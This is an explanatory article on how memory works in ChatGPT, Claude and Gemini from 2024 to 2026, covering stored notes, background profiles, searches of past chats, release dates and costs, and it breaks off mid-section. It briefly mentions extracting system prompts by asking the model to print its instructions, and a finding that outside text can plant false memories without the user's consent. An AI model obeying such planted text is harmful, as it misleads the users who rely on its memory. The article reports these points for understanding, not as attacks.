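# Memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 2024 to 2026, as signals of AI progress

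## How a chatbot can remember, and when each memory feature was released

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat assistants made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, respectively. They answer typed questions and requests using a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of writing how to continue a text. Early versions kept no information from previous conversations, so users had to explain their job, diet or half-finished project again each time. Between 2024 and 2026, the three companies released a series of features, which they call memory, to carry information from one conversation to the next.

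Some people who forecast AI progress watch these features closely because a system that remembers sounds like one that learns from experience. Whether it does learn depends largely on where it stores the information.

### Why a chatbot forgets

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context window. The weights are the numbers inside the model, many billions in a large one. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and they then stay fixed while people use it. The context window is the text the model can use when it writes a reply. It includes the conversation so far, any attached documents, and the system prompt, which is text the company places before the user's first message and usually doesn't show the user.

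Within a single chat, the assistant appears to remember because the earlier messages are still in the context window when the model writes its next reply. A new chat starts with only the system prompt in the window. The model can't draw on the previous day's conversation, because that conversation didn't change its weights. The company may still store the old messages for the user to reread, but they aren't in the new chat's window.

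Companies measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Release updates* (2025), Gemini's window in February 2025 was 32,000 tokens (around 50 pages of text) for ordinary users and 1 million tokens (around 1,500 pages) for paying subscribers. A long enough chat fills any window. In November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude began summarising earlier messages when a chat approached the limit. This lets the conversation continue, but without any details the summary leaves out.

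Enlarging the context window helps only up to a point. Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini 3's 1-million-token window by orders of magnitude, so only some of that data can go in. Google calls selecting and condensing the data to fit "context packing".

### Four places to keep a fact

Suppose a user types "I am vegetarian" in one chat and asks for dinner ideas in another a month later. The chatbot could store the fact in a list of notes, a written profile, a searchable archive or the model's weights.

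The simplest arrangement is a list of notes. The system stores a line such as "The user is vegetarian" apart from the conversation, then puts it into the context window when the user asks for dinner ideas in a later chat. ChatGPT's saved memories and Gemini's saved information both work this way. For Gemini, 9to5Google (2025) gave the example of a vegetarian who does not want meat recipes. The user can read and delete a note, but OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) warned that deleting the chat does not delete the note. If the user starts eating meat again, the note stays on the list, out of date, until someone changes it.

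For a written profile, a background process reads many conversations and composes a running description of the user, so nobody has to type "remember this". The description might list the user's diet along with their job, home town and dislike of long recipes. OpenAI calls its version dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a test in which a vegetarian asks for meal suggestions and evaluators check whether ChatGPT offers vegetarian food. The process revises the description as new chats come in, so the profile can keep up with a change of diet. But the process also leaves out some details. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, tells users that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation.

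With a searchable archive, a chatbot remembers by retrieval, which means searching stored text for relevant passages and placing them in the context window. A sentence such as "I am vegetarian" stays in the old chat where the user typed it, and the system looks for it when a later request makes it relevant. Because retrieval doesn't rely on notes written in advance, it preserves the user's own words and can find details that no note-taker would have thought worth recording. The archive can also contain material other than chats. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing the number plate of the family minivan, which Gemini then found in a photograph. Retrieval fails if the search misses the relevant passage. A request for dinner ideas shares no words with "I am vegetarian", so a plain keyword search would miss the connection,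 while a search that compares meanings has a better chance of finding it. Retrieval also fails if the system doesn't search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for past context only when it is likely to improve a reply.

Notes, profiles and archives all put a remembered fact, such as that the user is vegetarian, into the context window as text. The model itself doesn't change, however many times it reads that fact.

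Putting the fact into the weights would require fine-tuning, which is further training that changes them. A developer might train the model on requests for dinner ideas paired with meatless answers. The model would then suggest lentils without a note in the window, but the user would have no line to read or correct. Since a company normally serves the same weights to many people, each user's diet would also require a separately tuned version. None of the announcements in the table below describes tuning a model for an individual user.

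The companies do train their models on some of what people type, but this training changes the weights for everybody at once and has little to do with remembering one person. OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models unless the user switches this off. According to Woodward, Google does not train Gemini directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or photo library, but it does train on limited information such as prompts and the model's responses. In the tyre-shop example, such training is meant to make Gemini better at locating a number plate when someone asks for one, not to teach it the number.

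Forecasters are interested in continual learning, which is broader than storing a fact such as a user's diet. It means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the company has put the model into use. A cook who joins a vegetarian household knows the rule on the first day, and after a year she also cooks better vegetarian food. A chatbot can get the rule from a note, but authors disagree on whether notes, profiles and retrieval could ever produce the improvement in skill, or whether that would require changing the model's weights.

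### The releases, 2024 to 2026

Companies seldom release a feature to everyone on the same day, and sources sometimes disagree about when it arrived. Woodward announced Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Google apps, on 14 January 2026 and said access would roll out over the following week, but Google's *Release Notes* (2026) list it under 20 January. VentureBeat reported that Claude's memory reached Team and Enterprise customers together in September 2025, but Anthropic dates the Enterprise release a week later. When Google opened Personal Intelligence to free users in the United States in March 2026, MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026) reported that the rollout was starting immediately. Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users* reported that it would come to Google's AI search first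 and to the Gemini app in the following weeks.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's dreaming-based memory system on 4 June 2026 and later extended it to more countries and plans, according to *Neue Memory-Funktion* from the Austrian news site Kosmo. Gemini's personal context lets the assistant draw on past chats without being asked. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* reports which plans include the feature and whether it is on by default.

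European users often waited longer for memory features. In April 2026, Google released Personal Intelligence to paying customers worldwide, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026). But Gemini's recall of past chats, by then called "Memories", reached Europe that spring, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*.

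The newest memory feature is a page in Gemini's settings where users can see and edit what the assistant has stored about them. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google officially limits the page to American adults with a paid plan, but found it working on a free account outside the United States.

ChatGPT Plus and Pro, and Claude Pro and Max, are paid plans for individuals. Team and Enterprise are plans for organisations. Gemini Advanced was Google's paid tier until May 2025, when Google AI Pro replaced it. A dash means the source doesn't give that detail.

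| Date | Release | Plan | Region or language | Default setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Feb 2024 | ChatGPT: test of saved memories | Small share of Free and Plus users | — | User can turn it off | OpenAI |
| Apr 2024 | ChatGPT: launch of saved memories | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| 5 Sep 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories for more users | Free, Plus, Team, Enterprise | — | User can turn it off | OpenAI |
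| 19 Nov 2024 | Gemini: saved information | Gemini Advanced | English | Saves when the user asks | Google |
| 12 Feb 2025 | Gemini: recall of past chats | Gemini Advanced | English | Acts when the user asks | Google |
| 13 Mar 2025 | Gemini: saved information for more users | Beyond subscribers; no work or school accounts | Over 40 languages | Saves when the user asks | Google |
| 10 Apr 2025 | ChatGPT: reference to past chats | Plus, Pro; Team, Enterprise, Edu weeks later | — | On, unless the user had opted out of memory | OpenAI |
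| 3 Jun 2025 | ChatGPT: lighter version of the same | Free | — | User can turn it off | OpenAI |
| 11 Aug 2025 | Claude: search of past chats | Max, Team, Enterprise | — | Acts when the user asks | Anthropic, VentureBeat |
| 13 Aug 2025 | Gemini: personal context | Free and paid | Selected countries; EEA, UK, Switzerland later | On | 9to5Google |
| 11 Sep 2025 | Claude: memory | Team; Enterprise on 18 Sep | — | Off until the user turns it on | Anthropic, VentureBeat |
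| 23 Oct 2025 | Claude: memory for individuals | Max; Pro over two weeks | — | — | Anthropic |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence | AI Pro, AI Ultra | US | Off | Woodward |
| 2 Mar 2026 | Claude: memory for free users | All | — | — | Anthropic |
| 17 Mar 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence for free users | Free | US | — | MacRumors |
| 14 Apr 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence abroad | AI Plus, Pro, Ultra | Worldwide except EEA, Switzerland, UK | — | Android Authority |
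| By late Apr 2026 | Gemini: Memories | All | Europe | On | The Decoder |
| 4 Jun 2026 | ChatGPT: dreaming-based system | Plus, Pro; Free and Go later | US first | — | OpenAI, Kosmo |
| 10 Jul 2026 | Claude: redesign of memory | — | — | — | Anthropic |
| 25 Aug 2026 | Claude: memory extended to Cowork, its mode for longer tasks | — | — | Leaves out sensitive topics unless the user includes them | Anthropic |
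| 10 Nov 2026 | Gemini: Memory summary | Paid Google AI plans, adults | US, English | Requires Memory and saved activity to be on | Keverenge |

About half of these rows record an existing feature reaching more users. Claude's memory reached free users nearly six months after Team customers, with a separate announcement at each step, so counting announcements as progress would count the same feature several times. The delays do give some indication of how much computing power a feature needs. OpenAI could offer free users a version of dreaming that met its standards only after cutting the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five. Default settings reflect decisions about privacy and convenience and don't measure what the technology can do.

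The companies also caught up with one another quickly. In February 2025 Android Authority wrote that Gemini had an advantage over ChatGPT, which could not yet recall past conversations on demand. ChatGPT began to draw on past chats two months later, and Claude could search them by August. This speed suggests, but does not prove, that the companies were using methods they all knew.

In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic changed their memory designs in roughly opposite directions. In June OpenAI moved ChatGPT from separate notes towards a profile that a background process keeps up to date. Five weeks later Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with individual entries, which Claude reads and updates during a conversation. That autumn both companies turned their attention to agents, assistants that carry on with a task by themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announce "dots", agents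 that keep working between conversations, on 29 September, and list no new memory system in October. Anthropic opened a preview of its proactive agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October.

Memory releases count as signals of AI progress because people who assess AI often list lasting memory among the abilities that current systems lack. An assistant may write good code or summarise a contract in seconds, but it cannot grow into a job as an employee does if it forgets its earlier work. A forecaster who regards this as one of the last obstacles to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, has a reason to bring the expected date forward when a company announces memory. The forecast should move only as far as the release supplies the missing ability, and storing a fact about a user's diet is far short of learning from a year of work. Google's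 Venkatachary calls Personal Intelligence "a significant step on our journey towards AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Google sells the product, and the same document lists among the product's known faults that Gemini may suggest a steakhouse a week after a user has said "I don't usually eat steak".

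## Notes saved during a conversation

OpenAI announced a test of saved memories in ChatGPT in February 2024 but didn't explain how the feature worked. By the next day, the software developer Simon Willison had figured out most of it by asking ChatGPT to show him everything from the first words of its system prompt onwards. The instructions included a tool named "bio".

### From a remark to a stored note

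A tool in this sense is a program outside the model that the model can run by writing a message in an agreed format. The model only produces text. The software around it detects messages addressed to a tool and carries out the request.

Suppose a ChatGPT user mentions that she has just moved to Seattle. The model has instructions for the bio tool in its context window and decides whether the fact is worth saving. If so, it sends the tool a short sentence stating the fact. OpenAI's software saves that sentence with the date, separately from the chat. When she opens another chat, the software copies the saved sentences into the system prompt, so the model has them before her first message.

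*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows the format of the list in May 2025. The list was in a part of the system prompt headed "Model Set Context", with a number and a date on each line. One sample line, dated 4 May 2025, records that the user lives in Seattle. Khemani (2026), who spent a year reverse-engineering the memory of chat assistants, reports in his talk *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* that the whole list went into every conversation. The notes were so short that ChatGPT didn't need to search for the relevant ones. A hundred lines like the one about Seattle would come to roughly 2,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window.

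The exact wording may be inaccurate, because Willison and Embrace The Red both got their information by getting the model to print its own instructions, and a model can make things up when it does this. Embrace The Red found that some printouts of the list included "memories" that came from other parts of the system prompt, and that one mentioned three memory wipes that had never happened. The broad outline is more reliable, since OpenAI's later account also describes a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations.

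Willison called the design "delightfully simple". To build saved memories, OpenAI needed a model that could follow instructions and call tools, and a place to store a list. By May 2025, bio was one of seven tools in Embrace The Red's printout, along with tools for running Python code, using the web and making images. A model that can decide when to search the web can also decide when to write a note, so the 2024 release gives forecasters weak evidence of any new ability in the model.

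Only the judgement about what to write down depended on the model. ChatGPT already had custom instructions, a box where users type standing guidance. With saved memories, users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or, as OpenAI put it at the launch, let it pick up details itself. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later asks for help with a birthday card, and ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI also said it was steering ChatGPT away from noting sensitive matters such as health unless the user asked it to.

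### Missed details and stale notes

In June 2026, OpenAI described saved memories less favorably than it had two years earlier. It wrote that the system relied on strong cues to decide when to make a note, such as an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. If ChatGPT didn't write something down during a chat, it couldn't use it in later chats. That is a serious gap, because people rarely ask it to remember the facts that would help most. Someone who asks ten questions about underwater photography will probably mention their camera, but is unlikely to add "remember this".

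OpenAI published this criticism on the day it launched a replacement, so it had a reason to emphasize the old system's faults. Khemani had no replacement to launch, and he came to similar conclusions about the notes. He also complained that seeing each memory as ChatGPT created it made users feel responsible for the list while they were trying to have a conversation. OpenAI had added a "Memory updated" notice in September 2024 in response to feedback from its test. The notice gave people more control over their notes, but it also gave them the chore of checking them.

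Notes also go out of date. Khemani's own list included a note that he was going to Bengaluru, which was true when ChatGPT wrote it. When he gave his talk in 2026, he was in San Francisco and had no such trip coming up, but ChatGPT was still adding the note to his context window.

The bio tool ran once, when the trip came up. When the trip ended, ChatGPT didn't update the note, because it wrote notes only during a chat and Khemani had no reason to open one to report that he was home. Every later chat began with a system prompt in which he was about to leave for Bengaluru. If the note had a date beside it, as in Embrace The Red's printout, the model could have worked out that the trip was probably over, but it would have had to do so again in each chat, and the note would have stayed the same.

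A note like this is usually harmless, but it causes problems when the answer depends on where the user is. In OpenAI's example, a user back home in California after a trip to Singapore asks for a takeaway that is still open. Relying on the old note, ChatGPT says it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends 24-hour places there.

A list like this stores every fact without an expiry date, whether it is a vegetarian diet that may last forty years or a trip that lasts a week. The user can delete the Bengaluru line but has to notice it first. OpenAI has since added search, sorting, automatic prioritisation and a version history to the list for some plans and platforms. These make a long list easier to manage but don't identify notes that are no longer true. Deleting a note also doesn't remove the fact from the chat where the user first mentioned it, so someone who wants it gone has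 to delete both.

A note can also be false from the start. Embrace The Red has shown that text from outside sources can plant a false note without the user's consent.

### Gemini's saved information

Google followed in November 2024 with a feature it calls saved info. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests and adjust its answers* compared it to ChatGPT's feature at the time, and Google's documentation mostly supports the comparison. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, the user either types a note on a settings page or asks Gemini in a chat to remember something. Google's examples are all requests, such as "Remember that I don't own a car" and "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher". Gemini doesn't add a detail to saved info when the user only mentions it in passing, whereas ChatGPT might have made a note of it.

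This rule prevents surprises in the list, but it makes Gemini even more dependent on cues than ChatGPT was. It doesn't address stale notes. When Gemini uses a note, it usually adds the label "Your saved info" to the sources under its reply. This should help users trace a bad answer to an old note, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

The stored note can differ from the user's words. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* gives an example from Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for companies. An employee asks the assistant to remember that Roberto Moreno should review all new proposals for a certain project, and the assistant stores a sentence with Moreno's email address in place of his name. This is useful if the assistant has picked the right Moreno, which the employee can check because the assistant repeats the new memory in its reply.

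Sources differ on how Gemini uses the list. A writer for Android Authority who tried the feature compared it to pasting the same few sentences at the start of every new chat, which is very close to how ChatGPT's list works. Google describes a more selective process, in which Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether saved info or past chats would help. That description would fit a model that has the whole list in its context window each time and ignores whatever doesn't apply, or a separate step that picks out the relevant notes first. With a list of a dozen lines, the user would hardly notice the difference.

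Saved info soon reached free Gemini users. Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025) reported on 28 February that the rollout to them was starting, little more than three months after the feature's launch and about two weeks before the date in Google's own release notes. One would expect a quick rollout, because the feature adds a few lines of text to a chat and needs no extra processing between chats.

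### Claude's entries

In July 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with notes. According to Anthropic, the notes are sorted into categories, and Claude updates them as it chats.

Saving notes during a conversation mainly makes memory updates faster. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved. Claude updates its memory immediately, and the next conversation starts from the new date. Under the old design, the update could take up to 24 hours unless the user explicitly told Claude to update its memory. Claude decides what to save, as ChatGPT did in 2024, and users can also tell it to "remember this".

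Claude routinely updates its entries, which ChatGPT did not do with its early list. If Khemani had saved his travel plans in Claude and later mentioned that Bengaluru had been hot, Claude could have rewritten the entry during that chat. Anthropic describes updates as happening while people chat, so the entry would have had no reason to change if he never mentioned the trip again. The redesign should therefore help keep entries current on topics that users keep discussing, such as projects and deadlines, and help less with topics they drop. Anthropic hasn't specified whether Claude loads every entry into each new chat or opens only the ones relevant to the request.

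Claude's entries do expire in one setting. Some organisations limit how long they keep chats, and for certain of these, Anthropic deletes any entry that hasn't been updated within that limit. This rule would delete the Bengaluru entry. It could also delete an entry about being vegetarian, even if the user is still vegetarian, because deletion depends only on how long ago the entry was last updated.

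In August 2026 Anthropic gave users more control over the entries. Everything Claude remembers now appears in the settings under "Topics", where the user can open, correct or delete each entry, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religious beliefs and politics unless the user opts in. If the user does, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive, and it removes those entries if the user later opts out. Claude does not save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. OpenAI announced a similar rule on health in 2024, but ChatGPT users only had to ask for the information to be saved, without changing a setting as Claude users must.

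The move to entries also had drawbacks. Under the daily summary, deleting a chat removed its contents from Claude's memory within a day. The new entries remain after the chats they came from are deleted, as ChatGPT's saved memories do. Some memories could also be lost in the changeover. In a late-August version of its help article, Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something that they could export their old memory until 9 September and paste the missing part back in.

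Anthropic was still adjusting the design that autumn. In August, each project, a workspace for related chats, kept its memory separate from everything outside it. By November, chats in a project also used the user's general memory, and Claude could use notes saved in the project elsewhere, unless the user turned sharing off. The boundary matters because a note that helps in one setting may be unwelcome in another. In both versions, Anthropic set the boundary with a rule about where notes could be used.

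OpenAI and Anthropic each retired a design broadly similar to the one the other was adopting. OpenAI's help page now describes the list of saved memories as "legacy" and offers in its place "improved memory", the summary that dreaming keeps up to date. Anthropic's help page uses the same word for the daily summary that Claude's entries replaced. OpenAI's changes alone would suggest progress from simple notes to more sophisticated background processing, but Anthropic's do not fit that pattern.

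The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic were each fixing the faults they knew best. OpenAI's notes missed whatever the user didn't flag and then went out of date, and a process that rereads old chats helps with both problems. Anthropic's summary could be a day behind, and writing notes during the chat fixes that. A forecaster who judged progress in the summer of 2026 by type of design would have to count one of the two launches as a step backwards, although both companies presented theirs as an improvement and both may well have been right. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list of notes.

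## Profiles of the user written in the background

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a kind of memory that didn't depend on saving individual remarks as the user made them. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, traced the announcement to a social media post in which OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could now "reference all of your past chats". According to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the feature pointed towards AI systems "that get to know you over your life".

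ChatGPT could "reference" old chats by searching them or by working from a profile of the user. Suppose someone worked out with ChatGPT last spring why their boiler kept losing pressure, and now asks what the cause was. A search could find that chat and return the answer. A profile might record only that the user owns an old house and does their own repairs, which would help ChatGPT pitch its advice at the right level but wouldn't answer the question.

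A note that OpenAI published the same day suggested that ChatGPT used a profile of the user. It defined "chat history" as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones". Willison still guessed at first that ChatGPT was searching past chats, but he changed his mind after reading a study by Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red.

### Inside two accounts in May 2025

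Rehberger examined the system prompts of two ChatGPT accounts in late April and early May 2025. Below the list of saved memories, he found five more sections that users could not view or edit in their settings. The table lists their contents. The counts for preferences, highlights and insights come from his main account.

| Section | Contents | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Response preferences | How the user likes answers, such as in code blocks | 15 |
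| Topic highlights | Themes of past conversations, going back to late 2023 | 8 |
| User insights | Name, city, profession, publications | 12 to 14 |
| Recent conversations | Time, short title and the user's messages | About 40 |
| Usage data | Plan, device, account age, average message length | 17 on the web, 12 in the Mac app |

Together, the preferences, highlights and insights formed a profile of Rehberger. According to one highlight, in early 2024 he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember words and facts, many of them invented, to test its recall. His other account, which he had hardly used until a few weeks before, had no highlights, and its insights section read "Nothing yet."

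The list of recent conversations was closer to a transcript, but it left out ChatGPT's replies. An entry titled "Seattle Weather" contained the user's question about Seattle and a follow-up about Portland, but neither forecast. If the user asked the next day what the forecast had been, ChatGPT would have only the earlier questions.

Rehberger suspected that including ChatGPT's replies would have taken too much space and carried old errors, or instructions planted by outsiders, into new chats. Willison, who had worried about errors spreading this way, found the omission reassuring. Leaving out the replies also meant that ChatGPT kept a fuller record of what people asked than of what they had worked out with it.

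When Rehberger tested ChatGPT, it was probably not searching the user's whole history. He had expected to find a search tool, but none of the seven tools listed in his printout had a name that suggested searching old chats. He also asked ChatGPT three times about specific one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and each time its answer showed no record of them. Those three failures alone could also come from a search that works badly.

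OpenAI's documentation put no storage limit on what ChatGPT could reference. Rehberger reconciled this with the 40-chat list by supposing that the profile drew on all of a user's conversations. If so, any past chat could affect the profile, but ChatGPT could not look up details from most of them. That would be a much smaller ability than the announcement suggested, and a forecaster who took the wording literally in April 2025 would have overestimated the advance.

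People outside the company inferred all of this, and some details may be invented, as with the printouts of saved memories. Rehberger also couldn't tell how often the profile changed.

OpenAI may have updated different parts of Willison's profile at different times. An entry on his fondness for pelicans dated his conversations about them to between June and October 2024, although he had asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume in spring 2025. Another entry covered his programming interests up to April 2025.

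The pelican picture also showed how a profile can affect an answer without the user noticing. Willison had asked only for the costume, but ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town in California where he lives. When he asked why, it replied that he had mentioned being there before. He also had to rerun a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because ChatGPT already had his location from earlier chats. Anyone who judges a new model from a personal account with memory switched on could mistake information from the profile for the model's own ability.

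Willison disliked losing control over what went into the context window, but he thought the model had condensed his chats well. He called the design "yet another system prompt hack". Like saved memories, the profile reached the model as text. The new step was reading many conversations in the background and choosing what to keep, which relied on language models' existing ability to summarise.

### Dreaming

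OpenAI published its own account of dreaming in June 2026 and said the first version of the process came with the April 2025 update. It says dreaming produces a "memory state" for later chats. This fits the profile Rehberger found, although OpenAI doesn't mention his five sections or the limit of about 40 chats.

OpenAI called the first version Dreaming V0. It supplemented the list of saved memories because, as OpenAI acknowledged, it wasn't good enough to work alone. Dreaming V3, released in June 2026, was meant to work without the list. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, V3 did better at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time.

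Unlike the saved notes, a memory written by dreaming can change after the conversation ends. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This kind of process could have updated Khemani's old note about Bengaluru.

However, the passing of July doesn't prove that the trip took place. If the user's employer cancelled it and the user never told ChatGPT, rewriting the entry in the past tense would replace an out-of-date plan with a false memory. OpenAI doesn't explain how dreaming distinguishes completed trips from cancelled ones.

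### How two travel ideas became two trips

Khemani found a false memory of this kind in his own profile. While choosing between holidays in Thailand and Turkey, he had used ChatGPT to explore each one separately. He went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey, but his profile listed travel to both countries during overlapping periods of 2025.

The error probably arose when the process condensed the chats. People ask about flights, hotels and the best month to travel whether or not they have decided to go. A profile entry has room for a few keywords, such as the country and the year. If the process leaves out "considering", a trip the user only thought about looks the same as one they took.

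Khemani and his partner decided on Thailand in person, so his chats with ChatGPT contained no record of the decision. His email did contain flight and hotel bookings for Thailand, and he had given ChatGPT permission to read it by connecting the account. In his experience, ChatGPT still did not use those messages to correct its profile of him.

A better summary could have avoided the error without that information. "Considered Thailand and Turkey for 2025" would have been accurate, though incomplete. The dates also overlapped, so ChatGPT could have asked which trip had gone ahead. Khemani blames the product's design for this, because he thinks a language model can notice such a conflict and ask about it. If he is right, OpenAI could fix much of the problem without a more capable model.

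Errors like this can last because the profile influences the chats that the process later uses to update it. If Khemani asked for holiday ideas somewhere new, ChatGPT might leave out Turkey on the grounds that he had already been there. He wouldn't know it had been left out, so he would have no reason to say anything in the chat that the process could use to correct the entry.

ChatGPT users could find and delete a false note, but for more than a year they had no built-in way to see their profiles. Khemani could check his only because he got ChatGPT to reveal it.

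### What users can see

In June 2026 OpenAI added a memory summary, a settings page where users can read and correct what ChatGPT remembers about them. They can rewrite a passage, add something new or tell ChatGPT not to bring up a subject again. That last instruction makes ChatGPT less likely to mention the subject but does not delete the original chat or file.

The memory summary differs from the text that the model uses. OpenAI calls it a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that the page doesn't display individually. Khemani describes it as a model's summary of the profile, which is itself a model's summary of the user's conversations. A claim about Turkey could therefore be missing from the page and still affect ChatGPT's advice.

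A feature called memory sources gives users a second check. It shows which past chats, files or other material ChatGPT drew on for an answer, and lets the user edit or delete them, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported. For an answer about holidays, the sources might include the chat about Turkey, which would show that the trip was only an idea. But OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too.

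Claude's users could read their profile from the start. When Anthropic brought Claude's memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it promised them the "actual synthesis" rather than the "vague summaries" on other platforms, according to Dataconomy's *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* (2025). Khemani's comparison supports this sales pitch, as he found Claude's profile visible in settings while ChatGPT's was hidden.

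### Claude's daily summary

Anthropic introduced Claude's memory summary for Team customers on 11 September 2025. Until then, Claude had started every chat with no information about the user and searched old conversations when needed. Khemani had published an essay that same day describing this design as the opposite of ChatGPT's. Willison noticed that the new feature looked much more like OpenAI's. Claude kept its search tools and gained a profile of the user.

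Every 24 hours, a background process used the user's chats to rewrite Claude's summary of the user, which Claude received at the start of each new conversation. Anthropic designed the summary for work, and it covered the user's role, current projects, technical preferences and way of communicating. Anthropic's examples of who would benefit included sales teams following a client through several deals and executives tracking initiatives.

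Each Claude project had a separate summary, which Anthropic presented as a safeguard to keep confidential discussions apart from other work. A consultant could have one project for each client, and one client's plans wouldn't appear in a chat about another's. ChatGPT's profile had no such boundary when Willison wrote about it in May 2025. He asked for one, and OpenAI added memory limited to a single project that August.

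According to Anthropic's rules on deletion, Claude stored a summary with each chat, and deleting the chat also deleted its summary. The daily process could therefore have built the profile by combining these summaries, without rereading every conversation. This would also explain how the contents of a deleted chat could disappear from Claude's memory within a day, since the next version of the profile would draw only on the remaining chats.

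Users could also correct the summary, either in the settings or by telling Claude in a chat. According to Khemani, an edit made Claude rewrite the whole profile, and users could later remove an instruction that no longer applied.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says the older system summarised conversations after they ended. Other changes therefore waited for the daily run. Anthropic's help page still lists the older system for Enterprise plans.

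### What a profile costs

Khemani estimated that ChatGPT's profile of him was almost 4,000 tokens long, or about six pages, and had 16 sections packed with keywords. ChatGPT updated it every few days. Claude's profile was about 1,000 tokens long, written in full sentences and updated daily.

Anthropic's documentation confirms the daily schedule. The other figures are one user's observations from the first half of 2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed them. A person who chats less, or about fewer subjects, might have a shorter profile.

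Khemani divides the cost of a profile into keeping it up to date and including it in chats:

cost = (updates × cost per update) + (chats × profile length × price per token)

Suppose a user starts 60 chats in a month and the model costs $2 per million tokens it reads, a price chosen only for illustration. Including a 4,000-token profile in every chat adds 240,000 tokens, or $0.48. A 1,000-token profile adds 60,000 tokens, or $0.12.

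The formula counts the profile once per chat, but the model uses it for every reply. Providers can save the results of processing unchanged text and reuse them, which is called caching, so the actual cost depends on how well they do this.

The cost of updates could cancel out Claude's saving of $0.36. If ChatGPT updates its profile every three days and Claude updates its profile every day, ChatGPT makes 10 updates a month and Claude makes 30. Claude's 20 extra updates would use up the saving if each cost 1.8 cents. At the same illustrative price, 1.8 cents pays for reading 9,000 tokens, or about 14 pages, not counting the cost of writing the new profile.

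This comparison assumes that every update costs the same, which may overstate the cost of daily updates. A process that reads only new chats reads each one once, whether it runs daily or twice a week. Running it more often mainly adds the cost of rereading the existing profile. Rereading a 1,000-token profile 30 times would cost $0.06, while rereading a 4,000-token profile 10 times would cost $0.08. Claude's stored chat summaries would allow it to read only new chats, so its daily updates may have cost Anthropic little.

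A profile costs more to include in each chat as it grows. Khemani imagines that a designer with unlimited computing power would use the strongest available models to update the profile after every conversation and let it grow to 400,000 tokens. In the example above, including that profile in 60 chats would cost $48, more than twice the $20 a month that OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Plus in 2025.

The model also might not make good use of so much text. The article *From goldfish to elephants* describes research by Liu and colleagues on the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models often fail to find or use information deep in a long context. A model suggesting dinner might miss a fact about the user's diet on page 300 of a profile. Selecting what to include would matter even if tokens were free.

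At $0.48 each, profiles for 100 million of the service's hundreds of millions of users would cost $48 million a month, not counting updates. Free users pay nothing towards this, but Engadget reported that the 2026 release would bring dreaming to their accounts for the first time. They already had the lighter version of the chat-history feature.

OpenAI credits a roughly fivefold cut in computing power for this expansion. In the illustration, that cut would lower the monthly bill for 100 million people to $9.6 million. The company doesn't give a starting figure or explain how it made the saving. It could have used a smaller model, run updates less often, improved its caching or shortened the profile. Cutting the profile from 4,000 tokens to 800 would alone make it five times cheaper to include in chats, but free users would get less memory.

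OpenAI also says the improvements let it increase memory capacity for Plus and Pro users. Shorter profiles for free users could have freed some computing power for this, but OpenAI describes the whole system as more efficient, so at least part of the saving probably came from better engineering.

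## Searching past chats and connected apps on demand

A profile takes up space in every chat, even when it is irrelevant to the question. An assistant can avoid this by searching old conversations only when it needs to. Anthropic built Claude's first memory feature this way in August 2025. OpenAI released a similar search for ChatGPT in January 2026, and in the same week Google extended the idea to users' email and photos.

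### From question to answer

Suppose a woman discusses her boiler, which keeps losing pressure, with Claude, and they trace the fault to a leaking valve. A year later she opens a new chat and asks what the cause was. Claude's context window contains her question and a description of a search tool, but nothing from the earlier chat. Her question is about something already settled, which is a strong hint to use the tool.

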